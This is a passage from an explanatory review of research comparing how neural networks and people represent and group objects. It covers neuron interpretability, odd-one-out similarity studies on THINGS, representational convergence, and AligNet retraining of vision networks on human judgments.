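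In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's estimates for neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately because each can have its own meaning. By these estimates, about 90% of the halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to mix unrelated meanings because their original meaning spread to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some strings of computer code, and to some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the strings, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

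Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders. They used this to trace which neurons cause particular behaviour. This result and Cammarata's estimates make it harder to argue that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures.

The number of neurons that represent a single concept depends on what counts as a single concept. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates, from an audit of 500 randomly chosen neurons, that about 70% have one main meaning. thezvi points out that the 1.7% can't be compared directly with the 90% reported for Qwen, because the tools, the model and the standard all changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher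 Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary.

The looseness matters for comparisons with human categories because someone who sees enough examples of what a neuron responds to can often find a description that covers them. One neuron in the essay responds to the righteous feeling of finding that a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. People understand that description immediately, but few would come up with it if asked to sort sentences into groups.

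### Readable parts in an unfamiliar arrangement

Even if every neuron had a clear human name, the space as a whole could still group things in ways that people don't. Suppose a model has one neuron for being a bird and another for size, with a robin at (1, 1), a penguin at (1, 6) and a mouse at (0, 1). The robin is 1 unit from the mouse and 5 units from the penguin. The model has the category "bird" but still groups the robin with the mouse, because size affects the distances much more than being a bird does. In Nosofsky's terms, the model uses familiar dimensions but weights them differently than people do.

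Conversely, a model could have unreadable neurons and a thoroughly human set of categories. Turning the whole space by 45 degrees would mix size and birdness in both neurons, so neither would have a simple name any more. But all the distances would stay the same, as they did when slant and thickness were mixed in the handwritten digits. Cammarata's findings about neurons therefore don't contradict Shani and colleagues' findings about distances.

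Labels for individual neurons also don't show what the neurons do together. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that could take part in a plan to take over the world when it fires along with one for socks. Ordinary combinations cause a similar problem for anyone who relies on the labels. A user who knows that a model has a bird neuron still wouldn't know whether a search for birds will rank a robin above a penguin, because that depends on how the search combines the bird neuron with all the others.

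## Photographed objects sorted by people and by networks

Psychologists chose the categories for the 1970s word lists in advance, but with photographs, researchers can collect people's choices first and look for the categories afterwards. Most of this work uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects from almonds to satellites. Martin Hebart and colleagues, whose data supplied the noise ceiling described earlier, paid online workers ten cents for every 20 odd-one-out choices. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people remained after checks for careless answers. These cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so a statistical model has to estimate the rest.

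### From choices to dimensions

The model gives every object a list of numbers, none of them negative. Each position in the list is a dimension, and ideally the number there shows how much of one property the object has. To get the similarity of two objects, the model multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds up the results, which gives the dot product. The predicted probability that people pick object k from the triplet i, j and k is

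exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions:

| Object | Used for drinking | Round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mug | 1 | 1 |
| Wine glass | 2 | 0 |
| Tennis ball | 0 | 1 |

The similarities are 2 for mug and glass, 1 for mug and ball, and 0 for glass and ball. The model therefore predicts that 67% of people will pick the ball as the odd one out, 24% the glass and 9% the mug.

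Each object starts with 100 random numbers, one for each dimension. A program then adjusts the numbers to make people's choices more probable, while a penalty on their total pushes most of them to zero. The program drops any dimension that stays near zero for every object. The choices that Hebart and colleagues collected gave 66 dimensions, which predict 64.1% of new choices, close to the noise ceiling of 67.2%.

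Rotating a latent space changes its axes without changing any distance, as the example of the handwritten digits showed. The ban on negative numbers and the penalty rule out most rotations, so some of the readability of these dimensions comes from the method. The method isn't enough on its own, though, since Du and colleagues found no interpretable dimensions when they applied it to random representations.

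### Image networks and appearance

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people's odd-one-out choices with those of VGG-16, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They ran VGG-16 on 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, 13 of each, and recorded the 4,096 numbers it computed for each photograph just before the final classification step. They used the dot products of these numbers to work out the network's odd one out in each of 20 million triplets. They then used the same method to fit dimensions to the human and network choices, and got 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16.

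Two lab members who didn't know which dimensions came from people looked at the top-scoring images for each dimension and labeled it visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food"), mixed, or unclear. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Most of the human dimensions were semantic. VGG-16 had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions, although it was trained to name objects. The same pattern appeared in a separate check that used a language model's text representations instead of raters.

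Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did. This bias was smaller in CLIP, so learning from captions as well as photographs may reduce it. Mahner and colleagues add that the first stage of human object recognition may also depend mostly on appearance. The odd-one-out task measures a considered judgment, which people can base on everything they know about the objects.

### An animal dimension that includes cages

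Many of VGG-16's dimensions seemed at first to match human ones, and three standard checks supported that impression. The researchers made heat maps showing which parts of a photograph raised a dimension's score, used an image generator to create pictures that scored as high as possible, and edited the colour, shape or background of photographs to see how the scores changed. The results mostly fitted the names that 12 people had given the dimensions.

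The researchers then paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most closely, and looked for images that scored high on one and low on the other. The highest correlation was 0.80. But some photographs of animals scored very low on VGG-16's animal dimension, while cages, mesh and some natural objects scored high. Animals scored consistently on the human animal dimension. VGG-16's string dimension also included things that weren't string, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

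These differences were not visible in the top-scoring images because people and the network agreed on those images. A user who saw only them would reasonably call the dimension "animal" and be surprised when a cage scored high. The overall similarity tables for people and VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.55, which shows moderate agreement but doesn't identify the objects, such as cages, on which they differ.

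People and the network could also make the same choice for different reasons. To find the reasons, the researchers removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probabilities. In the example above, removing "used for drinking" cuts the predicted share of people who pick the tennis ball from 67% to 21%, while removing "round" raises it to 79%. "Used for drinking" is therefore the main reason for the choice. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and VGG-16 picked the same object but the dimensions behind their choices differed greatly, which a count of matching answers would not show.

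### Language models and meaning

Du and colleagues gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models and used their answers as data. ChatGPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received each object's name and a short description, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human set, so the equal numbers are not a finding.

| | People | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
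| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions that were easy to interpret | 62 | 60 | 57 |
| Dimensions that correlated above 0.4 with a human one | – | 31 | 42 |
| Objects closest to the centre of their own category | 87% | 83% | 78% |
| Dimensions per object needed to predict choices nearly as well | 7–13 | 3–8 | 2–10 |

The third row covers 1,112 objects in 18 categories, such as furniture and musical instruments. Chance would give about 10%. Both models captured much of the structure of human categories.

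The differences mostly concerned appearance. People had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things that neither model had. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people seemed to use broader ones such as food. In one triplet, people based their choice on the colour red, while ChatGPT-3.5 based its choice on whether the objects were protective. ChatGPT-3.5 worked from general descriptions, which don't give the colour of the object in the photograph. Gemini was given the photographs but still had no dimension for red or black.

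### How far the two studies conflict

Mahner and colleagues found that image networks relied more on appearance than people do, while Du and colleagues found that language models relied more on meaning. Du and colleagues also tested SimCLR, an image network that learns without labels or text, which had learned almost no semantic dimensions. This agrees with Mahner and colleagues' results. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from the choice of models.

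The method used to measure a model's similarities may also affect how well they match human ones. Mahner and colleagues calculated choices from models' internal numbers, while Du and colleagues asked models for answers. The latter also compared the two methods on two open models, using 48 objects for which they had human answers to every possible triplet. For Qwen2-VL, which accepts images, similarities from its answers correlated at 0.70 with human ones, and those from its internal numbers at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which accepts only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The gap for Qwen2-VL may reflect a difference in stage as well as method, because its internal numbers came from the part that processes images, before the language part had used them.

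The studies also used different standards for calling a dimension human-like. A correlation of 0.4 means two dimensions share only 16% of their variation. Du and colleagues named their dimensions by looking at the top-scoring images, the same kind of evidence that made VGG-16's animal dimension look human. Their conclusion that the models and people have much in common is well supported, but some of the 31 and 42 matching dimensions could well contain surprises like the cages.

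Later models can match people on visual dimensions too, at least in a narrow field. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had models that accept images and text rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks. They turned each model's ratings into points in eight dimensions, then rotated and rescaled the space to fit the human dimensions as well as possible. GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for how red or green a rock was. With ten dimensions, the last figure rose to 0.80. GPT-4o's ratings may therefore depend on hue, but only slightly, although two more dimensions also make a good fit easier to find.

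The points from GPT-4o and Llama 4 were even better than points based on people's own similarity ratings at predicting how people would classify 120 rocks. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a less noisy version of human perception. The human ratings were noisy, since most pairs of rocks had only one or two.

### The case for convergence

If networks grow more alike as they improve, their mismatch with people might shrink without anyone working on it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. Their main evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds become more alike in which items they represent as similar, even though vision models learn from pixels and language models from text.

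Huh and colleagues argue that a photograph of a mug and a sentence about it are both traces of the same world, so a network that models either kind of trace well enough should arrive at the same underlying facts. They suggest three pressures towards this convergence. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them. A larger network is more likely to find the best of those. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

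Independent studies support some shared structure. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with varied designs and training tasks, and found that some recur across networks, including dimensions for higher-level meaning. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment that matched images to words without paired examples, by comparing only the patterns of similarity within each model. The method classified 51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

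### A narrower version of the claim

The evidence for convergence depends on how researchers measure it. In one method, they take each photograph and its caption, list the ten nearest photographs in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, and count how many photograph-caption pairs appear on both lists. Other methods, such as representational similarity analysis, compare the whole pattern of similarities at once.

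*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size alone can raise these scores in two ways. The first is through width, the length of the list of numbers a model produces for each item. When that list is long compared with the number of items tested, two unrelated models can match quite well by chance on the whole-pattern measures. The second is through depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

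To correct for luck, they shuffled the captions so that each photograph had the wrong one, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They took τ, the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, as the new zero:

corrected score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Anything below τ counts as 0. If the raw score is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20.

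The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the main whole-pattern score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores did not rise systematically with model size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that performance and similarity are linked only under the neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near which others but not on how far apart they are.

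Even the agreement about neighbours is limited. Huh and colleagues' score for vision and language models rose with the models' ability but reached only about 0.16 out of 1, so most of the neighbours still differed. The score was far above the value of about 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Under the weaker hypothesis, two networks could agree that a mug belongs near a cup and still disagree about most of the odd-one-out questions used to compare them with people. Three objects drawn at random from THINGS, such as a canoe, an almond and a satellite, are rarely neighbours, so choosing the odd one out depends on longer distances, where Gröger and colleagues found little sign of convergence.

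The philosophers Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks converge on shared structure but reject the claim that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The structure might instead come from the methods that produce the representations, or from the data, all of which people on Earth generated. If it comes from the data, it could still be good for users, because the networks would be learning human ways of dividing the world.

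*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a state responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night, it could stand for horses or for horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. Correlations between similarity tables can't settle which. VGG-16's animal dimension presents the same problem in practice, because it might stand for animals, with some errors, or for a broader category that includes cages.

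### Size, training and neurons

Convergence among networks would help users only if it also brought networks closer to people. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks with human similarity judgments and found that a network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched those judgments. The training data and the training objective (what training rewards) mattered much more. Networks trained on larger and more varied collections matched people better than those trained on ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs, but the researchers thought scaling alone was unlikely to be enough.

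The networks also represented the human categories of food and animals well, but not those of royal or sports-related objects. A crown and a throne don't look alike, so a network that relies on appearance is unlikely to group them.

These results predate today's largest models, and in the rock study larger models generally matched people better, with notable exceptions. But larger models usually also learn from more data and more kinds of data, so a trend with size across different families of models could be partly due to the data. In a small comparison of ChatGPT-3.5 with the newer GPT-4, on 2,171 triplets, Du and colleagues still found notable differences from people.

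Comparisons with brains can also overstate the match because they usually test it in only one direction. Researchers fit a formula that predicts neurons' responses from a network's features, and treat accurate predictions as a sign of similarity. Muzellec and Kar (2026) also predicted the networks' features from the neurons' responses, and found that these predictions were less accurate.

Suppose a network tracks an object's shape, its texture and the background, while a group of neurons tracks only shape and texture. The network's features would predict the neurons perfectly, but the neurons couldn't predict the background feature. The usual test measures only how well the network predicts the neurons, so the network would get a perfect score even if the background strongly affected how it grouped objects. A small sample of neurons could also produce some asymmetry, because unrecorded neurons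 might carry the missing information. A useful control is to check whether one animal's neurons predict another's equally well in both directions.

### When the best fit is the wrong model

Similar formulas are common in studies of human choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a linear transformation, which stretches, shrinks and mixes a network's dimensions, greatly improved the match with people. A transformation learned from one set of human judgments also improved the match on two others. The networks evidently contained the human-like information, but the transformation can change how much each part of it counts. If a network gives size 20 times as much weight as use, a fitted transformation can reverse that and make the result look human even though the network's own distances don't.

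Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether researchers who use such transformations can still tell which network is most like people. Nobody knows the right answer for real people, so they simulated cases where they did know it:

1. They fitted a transformation for each of 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human choices from THINGS.
2. They took one of the fitted networks and used its predictions to generate artificial choices, with about as much disagreement as there is among people.
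3. They fitted all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch.
4. They checked whether the network behind the choices was the best at predicting new ones.

Avitan and Golan ran this 600 times for each amount of data. More data helped at first, but the right network won less than 80% of the time even with millions of choices. That is still well above the 5% expected from picking at random. The errors were systematic, however. Some networks tended to win on choices that others had generated, and some tended to lose on choices they had generated themselves. The researchers trace the errors mainly to how much the transformations changed the networks' similarities, and partly to how many dimensions the transformed spaces effectively used.

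Real studies are probably harder than this simulation, because the simulation always included the true source among the candidates, and no existing network is the true source of human choices. A narrow lead in a fitted alignment score is therefore weak evidence that one network represents objects more as people do. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, the top two networks after fitting had learned in very different ways. One was trained to match images with text, and the other was an ordinary image classifier.

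A score without fitting is usually lower, but it tests the network's own distances, so it is more relevant to people who will use the network unchanged. The fitted score is more useful to engineers who plan to build the transformation into the network, which is one way of retraining it on human judgments.

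## Retraining vision networks on human similarity judgments

A transformation fitted to human choices reweights a network's output but leaves the network itself unchanged. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used a method they call AligNet to retrain whole networks so that the distances between the networks' image representations would match human similarity judgments.

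### Lizards among the plants

The researchers argue that networks represent relations between closely related categories, such as breeds of dog, better than relations between broad ones. In an ordinary image classifier, they found that lizards were represented close to some plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, by team members Lampinen and Greff (2025), gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision networks pick the cat because they depend more on background colour and texture. Training on labels does little to prevent this, since it doesn't reward a network for placing lizards closer to dogs than to ferns.

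### How AligNet works

The human choices in THINGS cover only 1,854 photographs, and large networks trained directly on them soon fit those photographs too closely and lose other skills. The researchers therefore used the choices to adapt one network, the teacher, which then labelled far more photographs.

1. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a network trained to match images with text. The researchers keep its weights fixed and fit a linear transformation of its output to the THINGS choices. This raises its odd-one-out accuracy from 44% to 62%, against a noise ceiling of 67%. A penalty helps to keep near neighbours near.
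2. The teacher encodes about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, and k-means sorts them into 500 clusters.
3. A program draws 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
4. The teacher gives each triplet a soft label, which consists of the probability that each of the three pairs is the most similar.
5. Other networks, the students, adjust their weights until their own probabilities come close to the teacher's. This kind of copying is called distillation.

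For each triplet, the students' training reduces

loss = Σ p log(p / q) + λ × (squared change in the student's weights)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. The second term discourages the student from moving far from its original weights. Suppose the triplet is a lizard, a snake and a fern:

| Most similar pair | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
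| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lizard and snake | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Snake and fern | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first term falls from 0.54 to 0.03. A plain label would record only that the fern is the odd one out, while the soft label also records that the lizard is more like the fern than the snake is, and how close the decision was. The teacher also learned from soft labels, which came from a statistical model's estimates of how divided people would be on each THINGS triplet.

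No person judged any of the 10 million triplets. The students learn from an imitation of human judgment, and they can inherit its mistakes.

### The Levels dataset

To test the students, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people, with five people answering each triplet. They call the dataset Levels because it has three kinds of triplet. Broad triplets show three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three members of one category, and boundary triplets show two members of one category and one of another.

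The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a network picked the same photograph as most of the five people, before and after retraining. It covers four of the seven students.

| Network | Broad | Fine-grained | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier (ViT-B) | 36 → 68 | 46 → 60 | 89 → 94 |
| Captioning network (CapPa) | 43 → 66 | 49 → 60 | 70 → 93 |
| Image-and-text network (SigLIP) | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
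| Network trained without labels (DINOv2) | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not retrained | 61 | 61 | 90 |
| Agreement among people | 62 | 66 | 89 |

Before retraining, the classifier fit the diagnosis well, scoring 89% on boundary triplets but only 36% on broad ones, where guessing gives 33%. The fine-grained scores fit less well, since most of the original networks also fell well short of human agreement on those triplets. They were good at telling categories apart but not especially good at judging degrees of similarity within one.

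Retraining helped most on broad triplets. It helped less on fine-grained ones, where DINOv1, an older network trained without labels, stayed at 63%. Any gain on fine-grained triplets is a little surprising, because THINGS has only one photograph of each kind of object and so contains no human judgments about, say, two different mugs.

On broad and boundary triplets, the retrained networks scored higher than people did, which is possible because the two scores are calculated differently. If four people pick the fern and one picks the snake, a network that picks the fern matches the majority and scores 100%. The human score compares each person with the majority of the other four, so four of the five match and the score is 80%. A network that always gave the most popular answer would therefore beat the human score whenever people disagreed. The THINGS ceiling is different because it limits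 how well any predictions can match individual answers. The retrained networks still differed from the majority on almost a third of broad triplets.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, did about as well as the best original vision networks or slightly better. The researchers conclude that it falls substantially short of the retrained networks, which is true for broad triplets, but it beat five of the seven retrained networks on fine-grained ones. The tests also differed, since Gemini answered a written question while the retrained networks' scores were calculated from their internal numbers. Newer models may do better.

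The researchers also compared the networks' uncertainty with how long people took to answer. A network is most uncertain when it gives all three pairs the same probability. On broad triplets, the correlation between this uncertainty and human response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and between 0.48 and 0.51 after. Response time is a rough measure of human doubt, since it correlated only moderately with how much people disagreed. People may find a network easier to anticipate if it is uncertain about the same cases they are. But to calibrate their trust, they need to know when the network is wrong, and an odd-one-out question often has no right answer.

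### What the human judgments added

The students may have improved only because they copied a stronger network. A longer preprint of the study, released under the same title (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), includes two controls that separate the possible causes. In one, the students copied a version of the teacher that had not been fitted to human choices. In the other, the researchers fitted a linear transformation to each student without retraining it. The scores are for broad triplets.

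| Network | Original | Copying the unfitted teacher | Linear transformation only | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier | 36 | 56 | 41 | 68 |
| Image-and-text network | 47 | 52 | 68 | 68 |
| Network trained without labels | 57 | 49 | 66 | 69 |

About 20 of the classifier's 32 points came from copying a network that had learned from text, without using any odd-one-out judgments. For the image-and-text network, a linear transformation worked as well as full retraining, apparently because that network already contained the broad human groupings but gave them too little weight. The classifier needed deeper changes because it did not contain the groupings in a form that a linear transformation could bring out.

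Retraining rearranged the students' latent spaces in line with the human hierarchy. Photographs of the same basic-level category moved closer together, those of the same broader category moved somewhat closer, and those of different broad categories moved apart. Photographs of lizards, for example, were now grouped with those of other animals. The students also became much more like one another because they shared a teacher.

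In a further check, 49 people rated the similarity of pairs of photographs on which two retrained classifiers disagreed most. One classifier had been retrained with the fitted teacher and the other with the unfitted teacher. People's ratings correlated at 0.64 with the first classifier's similarities and at −0.12 with the second's. However, people were instructed to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured the first classifier. The second seemed to separate photographs by features such as colour and style, which is useful for some purposes.

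### Learning from one example

Retraining also improved performance on ordinary vision tasks. In one-shot learning, a simple classifier uses the network's representations to learn each class from a single labelled photograph. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on a set of pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. The new layout may explain the improvement, because a photograph of a lizard is more useful as the only example of "animal" when lizards are near dogs than when they are near ferns.

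According to the preprint, most of the one-shot gain came from the teacher and the distillation method. Fitting the teacher to human choices added a small but consistent improvement.

The researchers also tested distribution shift, where the photographs a network is used on differ from those it was trained on. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Every type of network improved on all four of these tests. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that people recognise but networks tend to mislabel. However, the image-and-text networks became slightly worse at recognising corrupted photographs and artistic versions of objects, such as sketches and sculptures.

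Another experiment shows that a vision network needs more than the ability to group things as people do. The researchers trained a network from random weights on the AligNet triplets alone. It nearly matched the other students on the THINGS choices and some of the distribution-shift tests, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a retrained image-and-text network of the same size.

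Later work broadly supports these results. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet networks with their originals. Average odd-one-out accuracy rose from 48% to 58%, and the retrained networks better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier evidence that matching human similarity judgments helps networks retrieve similar images but may make them worse at classifying.

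### An average person with no particular purpose

A network that agrees with the majority can still surprise an individual user. On broad triplets, a person's answer matched the majority answer of the others only 62% of the time, so even a network that always gave the majority answer would disagree with a typical person on more than a third of these triplets.

The right grouping also depends on what the user is doing. Moving lizards towards other animals helps someone sorting a zoo's photographs, but not a designer looking for pictures in matching greens, who may get worse results if the retrained network gives colour less weight. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested similarity between small, distorted image patches and found almost no change. But they used the networks' early layers, which the retraining altered least, so the result is weak evidence about the final representations.

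The researchers acknowledge that their networks ignore context and that judgments may vary between individuals and cultures. They add that human judgment has flaws that may be better left out of a technical system. A retrained network still represents each photograph as one fixed point, whatever the context or purpose.

### Letting context change the distances

Context-sensitive similarity, the method behind the earlier example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, is one attempt to remove this limit. Born and colleagues leave each photograph's point where it is and let a context picture, c, change how the points are compared:

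s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two points, and A_c is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context picture. In the simplest case, A_c has one weight for each dimension. Suppose the dimensions are "animal" and "vehicle", with the cart at (1, 1), the dog at (1, 0) and the canoe at (0, 1). With both weights at 1, the cart is equally similar to the dog and the canoe. If a picture of a deer changes the weights to 2 and 0.5, the cart's similarity to the dog becomes 2 and its similarity to the canoe becomes 0.5. The canoe is then the odd one out.

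This is close to Nosofsky's idea of stretching and shrinking dimensions, except that the method can also reweight arbitrary mixtures of dimensions. Born and colleagues note that human attention seems limited to certain fixed dimensions.

They tested the method on three original networks and their AligNet versions. The table gives each network's odd-one-out accuracy, which is the percentage of trials where it made the same choice as people who had a context picture in view.

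| Network | No fitting | Fitted without context | Fitted with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| Image classifier, AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |
| Image-and-text network | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| Image-and-text network, AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| Network trained without labels | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| Network trained without labels, AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |

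Context added 7 to 10 points beyond ordinary fitting, even for networks already retrained on human judgments. So AligNet had left out something systematic about how people compare things. With context included, retraining still helped the classifier a lot but made almost no difference to the image-and-text network.

A weakness of the data is that they can label two pictures as similar when the pictures have little in common. People originally saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into triplets by treating the two chosen pictures as a similar pair and an unchosen one as the odd one out. But someone shown a red ball might choose a tomato for its colour and a tennis racket for its use, and the triplets would then treat the tomato and the racket as similar.

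The method also needs a picture to supply the context, but a user's purpose is often not visible in one. The researchers leave goals and recent experience to future work. The method doesn't account for differences between people either, because it uses the same weights for everyone.

### Different features for different categories

The relevant dimensions may also depend on what is being compared. In *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025) looked for a separate subspace for each category that uses only some of a network's features. The features were the 4,096 numbers that the image classifier VGG-19 computes just before its final step. For each category, they ranked the features by how much each helped to match people's similarity ratings, added them in that order, and stopped where the match was best. This method, called pruning,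 leaves the values of the remaining features unchanged.

| Category | Variation in ratings explained by all features | After pruning | Features kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 34% | 60% | 869 |
| Transportation | 29% | 48% | 743 |
| Fruits | 8% | 19% | 626 |
| Vegetables | 10% | 22% | 543 |
| Furniture | 7% | 19% | 703 |

Pruning kept only one of the 4,096 features for all five categories, and about 1,500 were kept for none. The improvements from pruning are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the features and to measure the match. They had shown in earlier work, though, that pruning also improves predictions of ratings that weren't used to choose the features.

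Different features can carry the same information, so a small overlap between two sets of features does not prove that the subspaces differ. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore used each set to encode another 50,000 photographs and compared the main dimension along which the photographs varied. The correlation was 0.90 between the fruit and vegetable sets but 0.14 between fruit and transportation. The subspaces seem to reflect real differences between categories, and similar categories have similar subspaces.

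The best features varied even within a category. Comparing a gorilla with a zebra may involve overall body shape, while comparing it with another primate may involve hair or facial features. For animals, the feature sets from pruning on two separate halves of the similar pairs overlapped by 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those from two halves of the dissimilar pairs overlapped by 0.71. The feature sets from similar pairs and dissimilar pairs overlapped by only 0.22.

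These findings suggest a limit to any method that gives a network one set of distances for all purposes. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested AligNet on the same collection of ratings and found clear gains within animals and cars, but no apparent advantage over the control methods within fruits, vegetables and furniture. They suspect that THINGS contains too few examples of those three categories. Another possible reason, suggested by Bavaresco and colleagues' results, is that each category needs its own weighting. But their method requires someone to specify the category first, and some photographs fit more than one, such as a photograph of a fruit bowl on a table.

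Bavaresco and colleagues also tried a practical use, checking whether AI-generated animal pictures that people preferred were closer to real photographs than pictures people rejected. This was true in 65% of 1,000 random samples when they measured closeness with a pruned network, and in 60% with the full one. All the samples came from the same 89 preferred and 89 rejected pictures, so the small difference is less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent samples.

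### Agreement without a human partner

Participants in the *Nature* study judged photographs rather than a network's answers, so the study did not test whether people work better with the retrained networks. The studies of context and subspaces did not test this either. Lampinen and Greff call the work a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy systems, and a network that no longer confuses lizards with plants would plausibly make errors that people can foresee. A direct test could repeat Tucker and colleagues' trust survey with the original and retrained versions of one network, and measure whether people's confidence matches the retrained version's successes and failures more closely.

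## Examples chosen by a machine to help people decide or learn

Before AligNet, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) did test whether people work better with a network trained on human similarity judgments. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, they asked people to classify pictures with the help of labelled examples picked by a network. The network encodes the new picture as a point, finds the training pictures whose points are nearest, and shows them with their correct labels. The person then compares the pictures by eye.

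A network chooses examples by their distance in its latent space, while the person it is helping judges similarity by appearance. If the two measures differ, a picture of a moth that is right beside a new picture in latent space may look nothing like it. A teacher who picks examples for a student can run into the same problem.

### Learning labels and looks together

Liu and colleagues trained a single network on class labels and human judgments at once. To collect the judgments, they showed online workers a reference picture and two candidates, and asked which candidate looked more like the reference. They got 4,000 answers from 80 people for butterflies and moths, and 2,000 answers from 100 people for chest X-rays. Training reduces

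loss = λ × classification error + (1 − λ) × sum over triplets of max( d(r, p) − d(r, n) + 1, 0 )

Here r is the reference, p is the candidate the person picked, n is the other candidate, and d is distance in the latent space. If the picked candidate is 3 units from the reference and the other is 2.5 units away, the triplet adds 1.5 to the sum. If training moves the picked candidate to within 1 unit, the triplet adds nothing, because the picked candidate is closer than the other by more than the required margin of 1. Setting λ to 1 gives an ordinary classifier, and setting it to 0 gives a network that learns similarity but can't assign labels. The researchers used 0.5.

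The two goals can conflict because a person may find a butterfly more like a moth than like another butterfly. Such judgments made up about 16% of the butterfly set and 21% of the X-ray set. The researchers excluded them when training the network they tested on butterflies.

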